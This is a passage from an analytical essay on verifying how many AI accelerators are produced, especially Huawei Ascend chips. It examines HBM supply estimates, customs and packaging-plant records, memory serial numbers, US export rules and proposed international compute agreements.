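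Chinese companies were also buying HBM earlier in 2024, which may be why the residual was already large. But an analyst couldn't have separated their purchases from other buyers' or from errors in the estimates. Anyone who attributed the whole fourth-quarter residual to Huawei would have concluded that it bought 11 million to 14 million stacks, enough for 1.4 million to 1.7 million 910Cs, which is up to twice as many as the reported December shipments could supply.

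The fall in early 2025 is better evidence, since the residual dropped by more than half both in dollars and as a share of supply. But Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators were using more memory at the same time, which would have reduced the residual even if nothing had changed in China. Converting the residual into a number of stacks also required a separate estimate of Samsung's shipments.

### What remained for 2026

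Huawei could have reached the limit of 1.6 million accelerators only if it received every stack and no packages failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of its packages worked. On those assumptions, the stockpile was enough for only about 1 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI then subtracts the memory that Huawei used in late 2024 and in 2025. Its calculation is in gigabytes, but it can be converted into stacks:

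| | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, including failures | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, including failures | 6.1 million |
| **Left at the start of 2026** | **2.8 million** |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make another 280,000 working 910Cs. This number is very sensitive to the packaging yield and Huawei's share of the stockpile, both assumed to be 80 percent. With a 70 percent yield, the remainder would make 150,000 accelerators, and with a 90 percent yield, 410,000. Changing Huawei's share by 10 percentage points has the same effect.

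Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to its 2026 estimate to account for foreign HBM that it thinks Huawei obtained in 2025, after the controls began, though it calls this part of the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative".

| Model | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese memory other than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and diverted foreign HBM |
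| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Diverted foreign HBM |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | |

An inspector who knew about every HBM stack that Huawei used would count 750,000 accelerators and miss another 750,000. The 950PR has the same computing dies as the 950DT, which is about half as fast as an H100. At that speed, the missing accelerators would equal about 380,000 H100s, or 43 percent of Epoch AI's total for Huawei's computing power. That is less than 2 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so the error matters much more for a limit on Huawei than for an estimate of world supply.

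In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. They knew that Huawei could switch to slower memory but thought it unsuitable for training or running leading models at scale. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for processing prompts, a narrower job that depends less on memory speed. Because Huawei changed the design in response to the shortage, the forecast may have been wrong about the number of accelerators even if it was roughly right about the supply of HBM.

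The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is also less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, not from a count of parts. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This match is weak evidence of how many Huawei actually made, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei target.

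### Does the 950PR really have no HBM?

When Huawei announced the 950PR, it called the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, "our proprietary, low-cost HBM". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* uses the same description for the memory on a 950PR-based card, which has 112 gigabytes of HiBL instead of the chip's full 128. But TrendForce calls HiBL a "memory system" and uses the term HBM only for the faster memory in the 950DT.

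Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, for three reasons. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C, although both chips have 128 gigabytes of memory. In a picture that appears to show the chip, the large memory modules are too far from the computing dies to be HBM. The 950PR was also in mass production early in 2026, when CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR.

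The quantities support this view. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes of memory. The 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM have 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. If HiBL were ordinary HBM from Chinese factories, those factories would have had to supply Huawei with about five times as much HBM as Epoch AI thinks they could. However, Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed something between the two kinds of memory.

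A teardown could settle the question. Until then, if an agreement required Huawei to declare "HBM" without defining it, Huawei could describe HiBL as HBM to customers and as something else to inspectors. If HiBL fell outside the definition, an inspector could count 950PRs from SMIC's records of good dies.

The problem will probably continue after this chip. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei plans an Ascend 960PR and has brought its next generation of Ascend NPUs forward by several quarters. If the 960PR also uses slower memory, HBM records will keep missing a large part of Huawei's production.

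### How much HBM can China make?

As the foreign stockpile runs out, the HBM part of the count depends increasingly on Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* finds different obstacles in the memory dies, the base die and the packaging. The leading Korean and American makers stack their own dies, but CXMT works with outside packaging companies such as Tongfu. An inspector might therefore have to get a count of finished stacks from the packaging company rather than from CXMT.

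Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's HBM3 production survives the front end and 70 percent of that survives the back end, an overall yield of about 25 percent. On these figures, CXMT loses more in making the dies than in stacking them. Tom's Hardware warns in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that back-end work could limit supply even if CXMT has enough suitable dies.

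Estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 vary widely, and they use different units:

| Estimate | Stacks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | About 2 million | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
| Grunewald and Akula | About 7 million | About 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI | About 1.2 million, for Huawei only | 240,000 950DTs, with four stacks each |

Epoch AI's stack count here is calculated from its accelerator estimate, assuming that 80 percent of packages work. The three estimates look closer in accelerators than in stacks, partly because the 950DT needs half as many stacks as the 910C. Before losses, two million stacks would be enough for 250,000 of the 910C or 500,000 of the 950DT.

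Grunewald and Akula refer to 7 million "dies", but their result only works if they mean stacks. They assume eight stacks per accelerator and a 70 percent packaging yield, so 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 accelerators. If the 7 million were memory dies, with eight in each stack, they would be enough for only 77,000.

Timing affects Epoch AI's estimate even more than packaging yield does. The estimate starts from a forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. An analyst who multiplied 30,000 by twelve and ignored the delay would get almost a million 950DTs, about four times Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

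CXMT also has good commercial reasons to make memory other than HBM. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary memory and LPDDR brought in about 99 percent of its revenue in 2025. Ordinary memory is more profitable for CXMT than HBM, and a wafer yields more than three times as much of it. The plans in CXMT's share prospectus don't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the company to expand HBM production, partly under pressure from the Chinese government.

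### The latest evidence

Reports from the last few months suggest that even 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM was too optimistic for 2026. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. If Epoch AI's five-month delay is right, almost none of that memory will be in a finished accelerator before 2027.

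CXMT could have supplied the older HBM3 earlier in the year, but in June Wang and colleagues thought it was still struggling to produce a stable supply. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume by late November. If Huawei made none of the 240,000 accelerators and the rest of Epoch AI's estimate was right, the total would fall to 1.26 million. The 950PR would then account for 60 percent of that total, and an HBM count would miss more than half of it.

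Prices also point to a shortage. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory became more expensive. The increases are consistent with memory limiting production, but they don't show how many accelerators each company made.

Huawei may have another source of HBM that none of these estimates includes. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei will present a custom HBM design at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. A conference paper doesn't establish that the design is in production. But if Huawei or an unnamed partner is already making HBM, an inspector could have complete records from CXMT and XMC and still count too few accelerators.

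## Who holds the records, and could an inspector rely on them?

The best records for counting accelerators belong to private companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The table describes the records each company would normally need to run its business.

| Record | What it counts | Who can see it now | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant's lot and test data | Good and failed packages of each product | The plant, and presumably the designer | Depends on company policy and contracts |
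| Memory maker's shipments | Stacks of each type sent to each customer | The maker and the customer | At least five years for invoices in South Korea |
| Designer's purchases and inventory | Parts bought, and accelerators in stock and sold | The designer and its auditors | Depends on company policy and tax law |
| Customs entries | Value, weight and sometimes units, by product category | Customs officials; the public sees only totals | Totals indefinitely, single entries probably for some years |
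| Company filings | Revenue, inventory and commitments, in dollars | Everyone | Indefinitely |

A packaging plant processes packages in batches called lots, and for each lot it presumably records the dates, the machines and the packages that passed. An inspector should ask for these lot records rather than monthly totals because they are harder to falsify. Someone could remove 100,000 accelerators from a monthly total by changing one number, but to remove them from the lot records, they would have to delete 100,000 test results and explain what the machines were doing at the time.

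Records that support a company's accounts are the most likely to survive. Taiwan's Business Entity Accounting Act requires companies to keep invoices and other vouchers for at least five years and account books for ten, and South Korea's Commercial Act sets the same periods. An inspector who arrived at the start of 2027 could therefore expect to find invoices dating back to about 2022, the year Nvidia released the H100. Plants may discard test data sooner, since they have less reason to keep it once a product is out of warranty.

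Some companies also track individual parts. According to Micron's *Product Marks, Product Labels, and Packaging Labels* (2026), most of its memory components have a unique laser-inscribed number so that Micron can trace them. The marks also include a date and codes for the countries where Micron made the wafer and packaged the part. If Micron can trace ordinary memory chips individually, it can probably do the same for HBM, its most expensive product, although the document isn't specifically about HBM.

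### What customs data show

Customs entries are the only records in the table that a government already holds for nearly every shipment across its border, but their product categories are too broad to isolate HBM.

All memory chips share the international code 8542.32, and each country can add its own digits. Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 8542321010*, a page on an unofficial tariff site, lists a ten-digit South Korean code for DRAM, which customs officials measure in both units and kilograms. But analysts usually look for HBM in another category, multi-chip packages. Wccftech labels that category "MCP (HBM)" in a breakdown of Korean customs data, and DIGITIMES used it in August 2025 to follow HBM shipments to Taiwan. South Korea revised its trade statistics in May 2026, but the new memory categories are DRAM, NAND flash and "others", according to Asia Business Daily's *Government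 Overhauls Export Statistics After Six Years*. Taiwan uses the same first six digits but may subdivide memory differently, so an inspector would do better to match individual shipments than to compare the two countries' totals.

Little of the weight recorded in the Korean category can be HBM. A stack is about 11 millimeters square, and JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an industry standard, gives its thickness as 0.72 millimeters. A block of silicon that size weighs about 0.2 grams, so at $300 a stack, a kilogram of stacks would be worth about $1.5 million. Wccftech gives the average value of multi-chip packages as $78,752 a kilogram, so HBM can be at most about 5 percent of the recorded weight. The rest must be other products, such as memory for phones, or possibly packing material. An analyst who divided the total weight by the weight of a stack would overcount the stacks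 by a factor of at least 19.

Value is a better guide than weight, but it rises with prices. According to TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026), South Korea exported 3,242 tons of semiconductors in April 2026, about 12 percent less than a year earlier, while their value rose 173.5 percent to $31.9 billion. An analyst who assumed constant prices would have concluded that the quantity exported had almost tripled.

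Customs data may be more useful for finding packaging plants than for counting accelerators. SemiAnalysis's *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) uses Korean memory exports to Malaysia and the United States as a sign of how much EMIB packaging Intel is doing, because Intel has a packaging plant in Malaysia. In August, DIGITIMES reported SemiAnalysis's finding that HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan toward Malaysia. Intel didn't say until December that it had started making the first batches for an outside EMIB-T customer, so customs data could have given several months' warning.

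The data could also have misled an analyst. Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* reports that Korean chip exports to Malaysia had already risen 99.3 percent in the first ten months of 2025, and attributes the growth to back-end work in general. Goods can also travel through a third place, so a customs entry may give only the next stop rather than the final user. SemiAnalysis reports that China's memory exports to Hong Kong rose 338 percent in the year to April 2026, and suspects that some companies are routing goods this way to avoid trade restrictions.

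### One delivery, several records

When SK hynix sends HBM to TSMC for Nvidia's accelerators, at least six organizations in three countries should have a record of it:

- *SK hynix* records the lots it packed and sends an invoice.
- *Korean customs* receives an export declaration.
- *The airline* issues a document for the cargo.
- *Taiwanese customs* receives an import declaration.
- *TSMC* records the stacks when they arrive and again when it uses them.
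- *Nvidia* records the purchase, either of the memory itself or of the finished packages.

An inspector can check each delivery on SK hynix's list against TSMC's records, using the part number, lot number and quantity. Some differences are normal. If SK hynix shipped 1 million stacks in December and TSMC received 940,000, the other 60,000 should appear in TSMC's January records. If they don't, the inspector knows which deliveries to ask about.

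These six records aren't independent counts. TSMC may simply scan the label SK hynix put on the box, and the customs declarations probably repeat the quantity on the invoice. If the label is wrong, all the later records can be wrong in the same way. Comparing the records therefore works best for catching someone who alters one afterward. The buyer does have a reason to check the quantity, since it pays for every stack.

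To hide 100,000 B200s by deleting deliveries, the companies would have to alter their own records, account for some $290 million of missing memory, and get two customs agencies and an airline to change their entries. But the physical shipment would be easy to overlook. The roughly 816,000 memory stacks would weigh only about 165 kilograms before packing. They would make up 0.005 percent of South Korea's chip exports in April 2026 by weight and about 0.9 percent by value.

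Someone could also record every delivery but lie about the customer. When Huawei bought TSMC wafers through a shell company, the seller's and buyer's records may have agreed. To catch this, an inspector has to find out who owns the buyer and where the finished accelerators went.

The easiest way to hide accelerators may be to exaggerate the number of failed packages. Suppose a plant assembles 5 million packages and 98 percent of them work, but it reports a yield of 96 percent. It then has 100,000 undeclared accelerators. The records of memory, substrates and packaging wafers all match because the plant did use those parts. Nobody outside the plant has to lie, and 96 percent is a believable yield.

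An inspector can counter this by requiring the plant to keep its failed packages until someone has counted them. In this example, the plant should have 200,000 failed packages but would have only 100,000. It could try to make up the difference with dummies, so the inspector would need to test or open a sample of the packages. A plant that normally destroys its scrap would have to change its procedures before the agreement took effect.

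### When one government controls the whole chain

Matching records across borders offers little protection if memory, packaging and design are all in one country. China is the clearest case. If CXMT makes the memory, a Chinese company packages it and Huawei sells the accelerator, no delivery has to cross a border and no foreign company has to receive an invoice. The government could order all three to keep a second, false set of books. An inspector could then compare their records as carefully as in the SK hynix example and find no discrepancy.

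Foreign suppliers of substrate materials and chipmaking equipment would still have some useful records, but these are too far from the finished accelerator to give an accurate count. The inspector would have to rely much more on visits, cameras and interviews.

The records in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would also reassure some governments more than others. An American official may consider matching records from a Korean supplier and a Taiwanese packager good evidence, but a Chinese official might worry that Washington had persuaded both companies to falsify them, since the United States already has great influence over whom they can sell to. China would probably want its own inspectors in those plants, just as the United States would want inspectors in China's.

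More of the American supply chain may also end up inside the United States. TSMC already makes Blackwell dies in Arizona, and Amkor has agreed to package chips there. If Micron supplied American-made HBM, Nvidia's accelerators could go from wafer to finished package without leaving the country. Moving production to reduce the risk of a war over Taiwan would then make it harder for other countries to check the number of accelerators.

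### The serial number in each stack

One kind of HBM record stays with the accelerator. Under the JEDEC standard, each stack stores an 82-bit identification record that gives the manufacturer, the factory, the year and week of production, the memory's density and a unique 34-bit serial number. A tester reads it through a slow connection separate from the one that carries ordinary data.

The standard dates from 2015, but later generations of HBM have kept the feature. Vatsal Patel explains in *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (2024), a post for the chip-design software company Cadence, that the test connection has been part of HBM through HBM3 and can return a unique device number.

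If a manufacturer numbers its products in order, an analyst can estimate how many it has made from a small sample. The Allies did this with German tanks in the Second World War. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the results with German records after the war. The records showed that Germany made 342 tanks in August 1942. The estimate from serial numbers was 327, while the estimate from conventional intelligence was 1,550.

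The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the numbers start at 1 and that every unit is equally likely to be in the sample:

estimated total = highest number + highest number ÷ sample size − 1

The highest number in the sample is usually a little below the total, so the formula adds the average gap between the sampled numbers. Suppose an analyst reads the numbers on nine stacks and the highest is 900,000. The estimate is 900,000 + 100,000 − 1, or about 1 million stacks, enough for 125,000 B200s before losses. The typical error is about 10 percent with nine stacks and about 1 percent with 99.

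The tank analysts used serial numbers that applied specifically to tanks and their parts, an advantage a chip analyst might not have. SK hynix's numbers would presumably cover all its HBM, including stacks for AMD and Google, so the analyst would still need to know how many went to Nvidia. Each factory might also have its own sequence. The eight stacks in one B200 may come from the same lot, in which case reading all eight would add little information to reading one.

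A manufacturer can defeat the method by not numbering its stacks in order. The JEDEC standard requires the numbers to be unique but not sequential. A 34-bit number has about 17.2 billion possible values. If SK hynix picked the numbers at random, the formula would give an estimate of around 17 billion stacks, enough for more than 2 billion B200s, however many the company had really made. A manufacturer could also use the digits for something else, such as the die's position on the wafer.

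Random numbers would still be useful to an inspector who has the manufacturer's list. Suppose SK hynix gives inspectors the numbers of 8 million stacks that it shipped for B200s. The inspectors find 7.2 million of them in declared accelerators and 160,000 in failed packages. The remaining 640,000 stacks are enough for 80,000 accelerators. A simple total would reveal the same shortage, but the list would also show when SK hynix shipped each missing stack and to whom, which would give the inspectors a much better idea of where to look.

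Inspectors could discover that the manufacturer had left stacks off the list by finding a stack whose number wasn't on it. If 1 percent of accelerators had unlisted memory, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But inspectors would have to sample from all accelerators, and the undeclared ones would probably be in a building they didn't know about.

Reading the numbers also depends on the accelerator's designer, because the memory's test connection runs to other parts of the package. Nvidia would have to provide a way to read them, and could in principle program the accelerator to return false numbers. Inspectors could guard against this by taking a few accelerators apart and testing the memory directly. No one seems to have tried any of these methods on AI accelerators, so it is unclear how well they would work.

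### The American foundry rule

The United States already asks packagers to report what is inside some chips, though not how many they make. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule for chip factories and packagers, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that chip factories had found it hard to tell whether customers were misdescribing their designs. The agency also worried that a customer could order dies just below the limit and then have another company combine them into a more powerful package.

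The rule covers logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer processes and anything more advanced. It presumes that such a chip is a restricted data-center chip unless the exporter can show one of the following:

- The designer is on the government's approved list or qualifies as an "authorized" designer.
- The chip factory packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
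- A packager on a separate approved list attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The packager doesn't need to see the design, because the rule defines a die's transistor count as its area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. At an invented density of 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a package could contain just under 300 square millimeters of silicon. A B200 has more than 1,600, so it would be at least five times the limit.

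An attestation that a package is below the limit does not show how many such packages exist. The rule requires chip factories to report quantities every quarter, along with product names and any model numbers they know, but only for authorized designers. Approved designers are exempt, and the original list of 33 included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, so the reports leave out nearly all the leading accelerators.

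The agency chose to collect these reports from chip factories because there are so few factories, which is also this proposal's argument for using packaging plants. The agency could get a much better count by extending the same form to every designer and asking packagers for the number of good packages. It could start with its list of approved packagers. The original list had 24 companies, including TSMC, Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung, though many of them probably don't package AI accelerators.

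The rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has changed it twice this year. In April, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31. In November, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in countries that need a license for advanced AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. This change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An attestation from a packager may therefore no longer be enough for some customers, but the exemption for Nvidia and other approved designers matters far more for counting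 accelerators.

Another American rule requires some companies to report chips in units rather than dollars. Under a licensing policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, companies applying to export certain AI chips must state how many they have shipped within the United States. The count covers only the models in the application, and only shipments up to the date when the company applies.

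US export rules have long required companies to keep documents for five years. The 2025 rule applies this requirement to companies that ask to join the approved lists, but only for the documents that support their requests, not every factory test result.

### What proposed agreements would require

Proposals for international agreements go much further than the American rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would track production from HBM and logic dies through server assembly. Tracking an accelerator into a server makes it harder to divert after the packaging plant has counted it.

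Scher and Thiergart suggest using human inspectors, cameras and employee interviews in chip factories. The inspectors would also check whether a factory had the capacity it claimed, which could expose a plant that reported low output while buying enough equipment to make far more. The same measures would suit packaging plants, where cameras could cover the finished packages and the scrap.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that these proposals would help governments less in finding hidden accelerators than in monitoring declared ones. Seven of the eight proposals they compared include a registry of chip locations, but only five protect whistleblowers, and two have no measures for detecting hidden computing facilities. The categories in their comparison include inspections of chip factories but not of packaging or memory plants, although the draft treaty covers those steps.

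The paper divides the job into three parts: monitoring known accelerators, tracking new ones and finding existing ones. It considers the first two feasible with today's concentrated supply chain and argues that, in the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, and doesn't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

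### New production and past output

Records are much more useful for tracking new accelerators than for working out how many already exist. Once an agreement is in force, inspectors can choose what a plant must record, watch the work and investigate a discrepancy while the workers still remember what happened. A missing record would itself be a violation. For accelerators from 2022, inspectors have to use whatever the companies kept, and a missing record may only mean that someone deleted old files.

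To find out whether a country is hiding older accelerators, inspectors would need to calculate:

undeclared accelerators = past production + imports − exports − declared accelerators − those destroyed

Koopmanschap and Barten use a similar calculation for the whole world. They start with Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

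But the limit is only as accurate as the production estimate. If Epoch AI's total is 5 percent too low, another million chips exist and the limit doubles. As with nuclear archaeology, a small percentage error in past production can exceed the amount inspectors are looking for.

The draft treaty would ban groups of accelerators with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A production count could not rule out a few missing servers among 20 million chips. It could only help to rule out larger hidden stockpiles, and inspectors would need other methods for smaller ones. Satellites can reliably detect a data center with about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but 100 would fit in a shipping container.

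If new production is under control, governments have to search for old accelerators only once, when the agreement begins. Accelerators also break and become obsolete, so a hidden stockpile would matter less each year. The search would be easier if companies still had their records, but the five-year retention requirement for the oldest H100 invoices may expire in 2027 or 2028. Governments could require packaging plants and memory makers to start preserving their lot records and serial numbers now, before any agreement and without having to disclose them.
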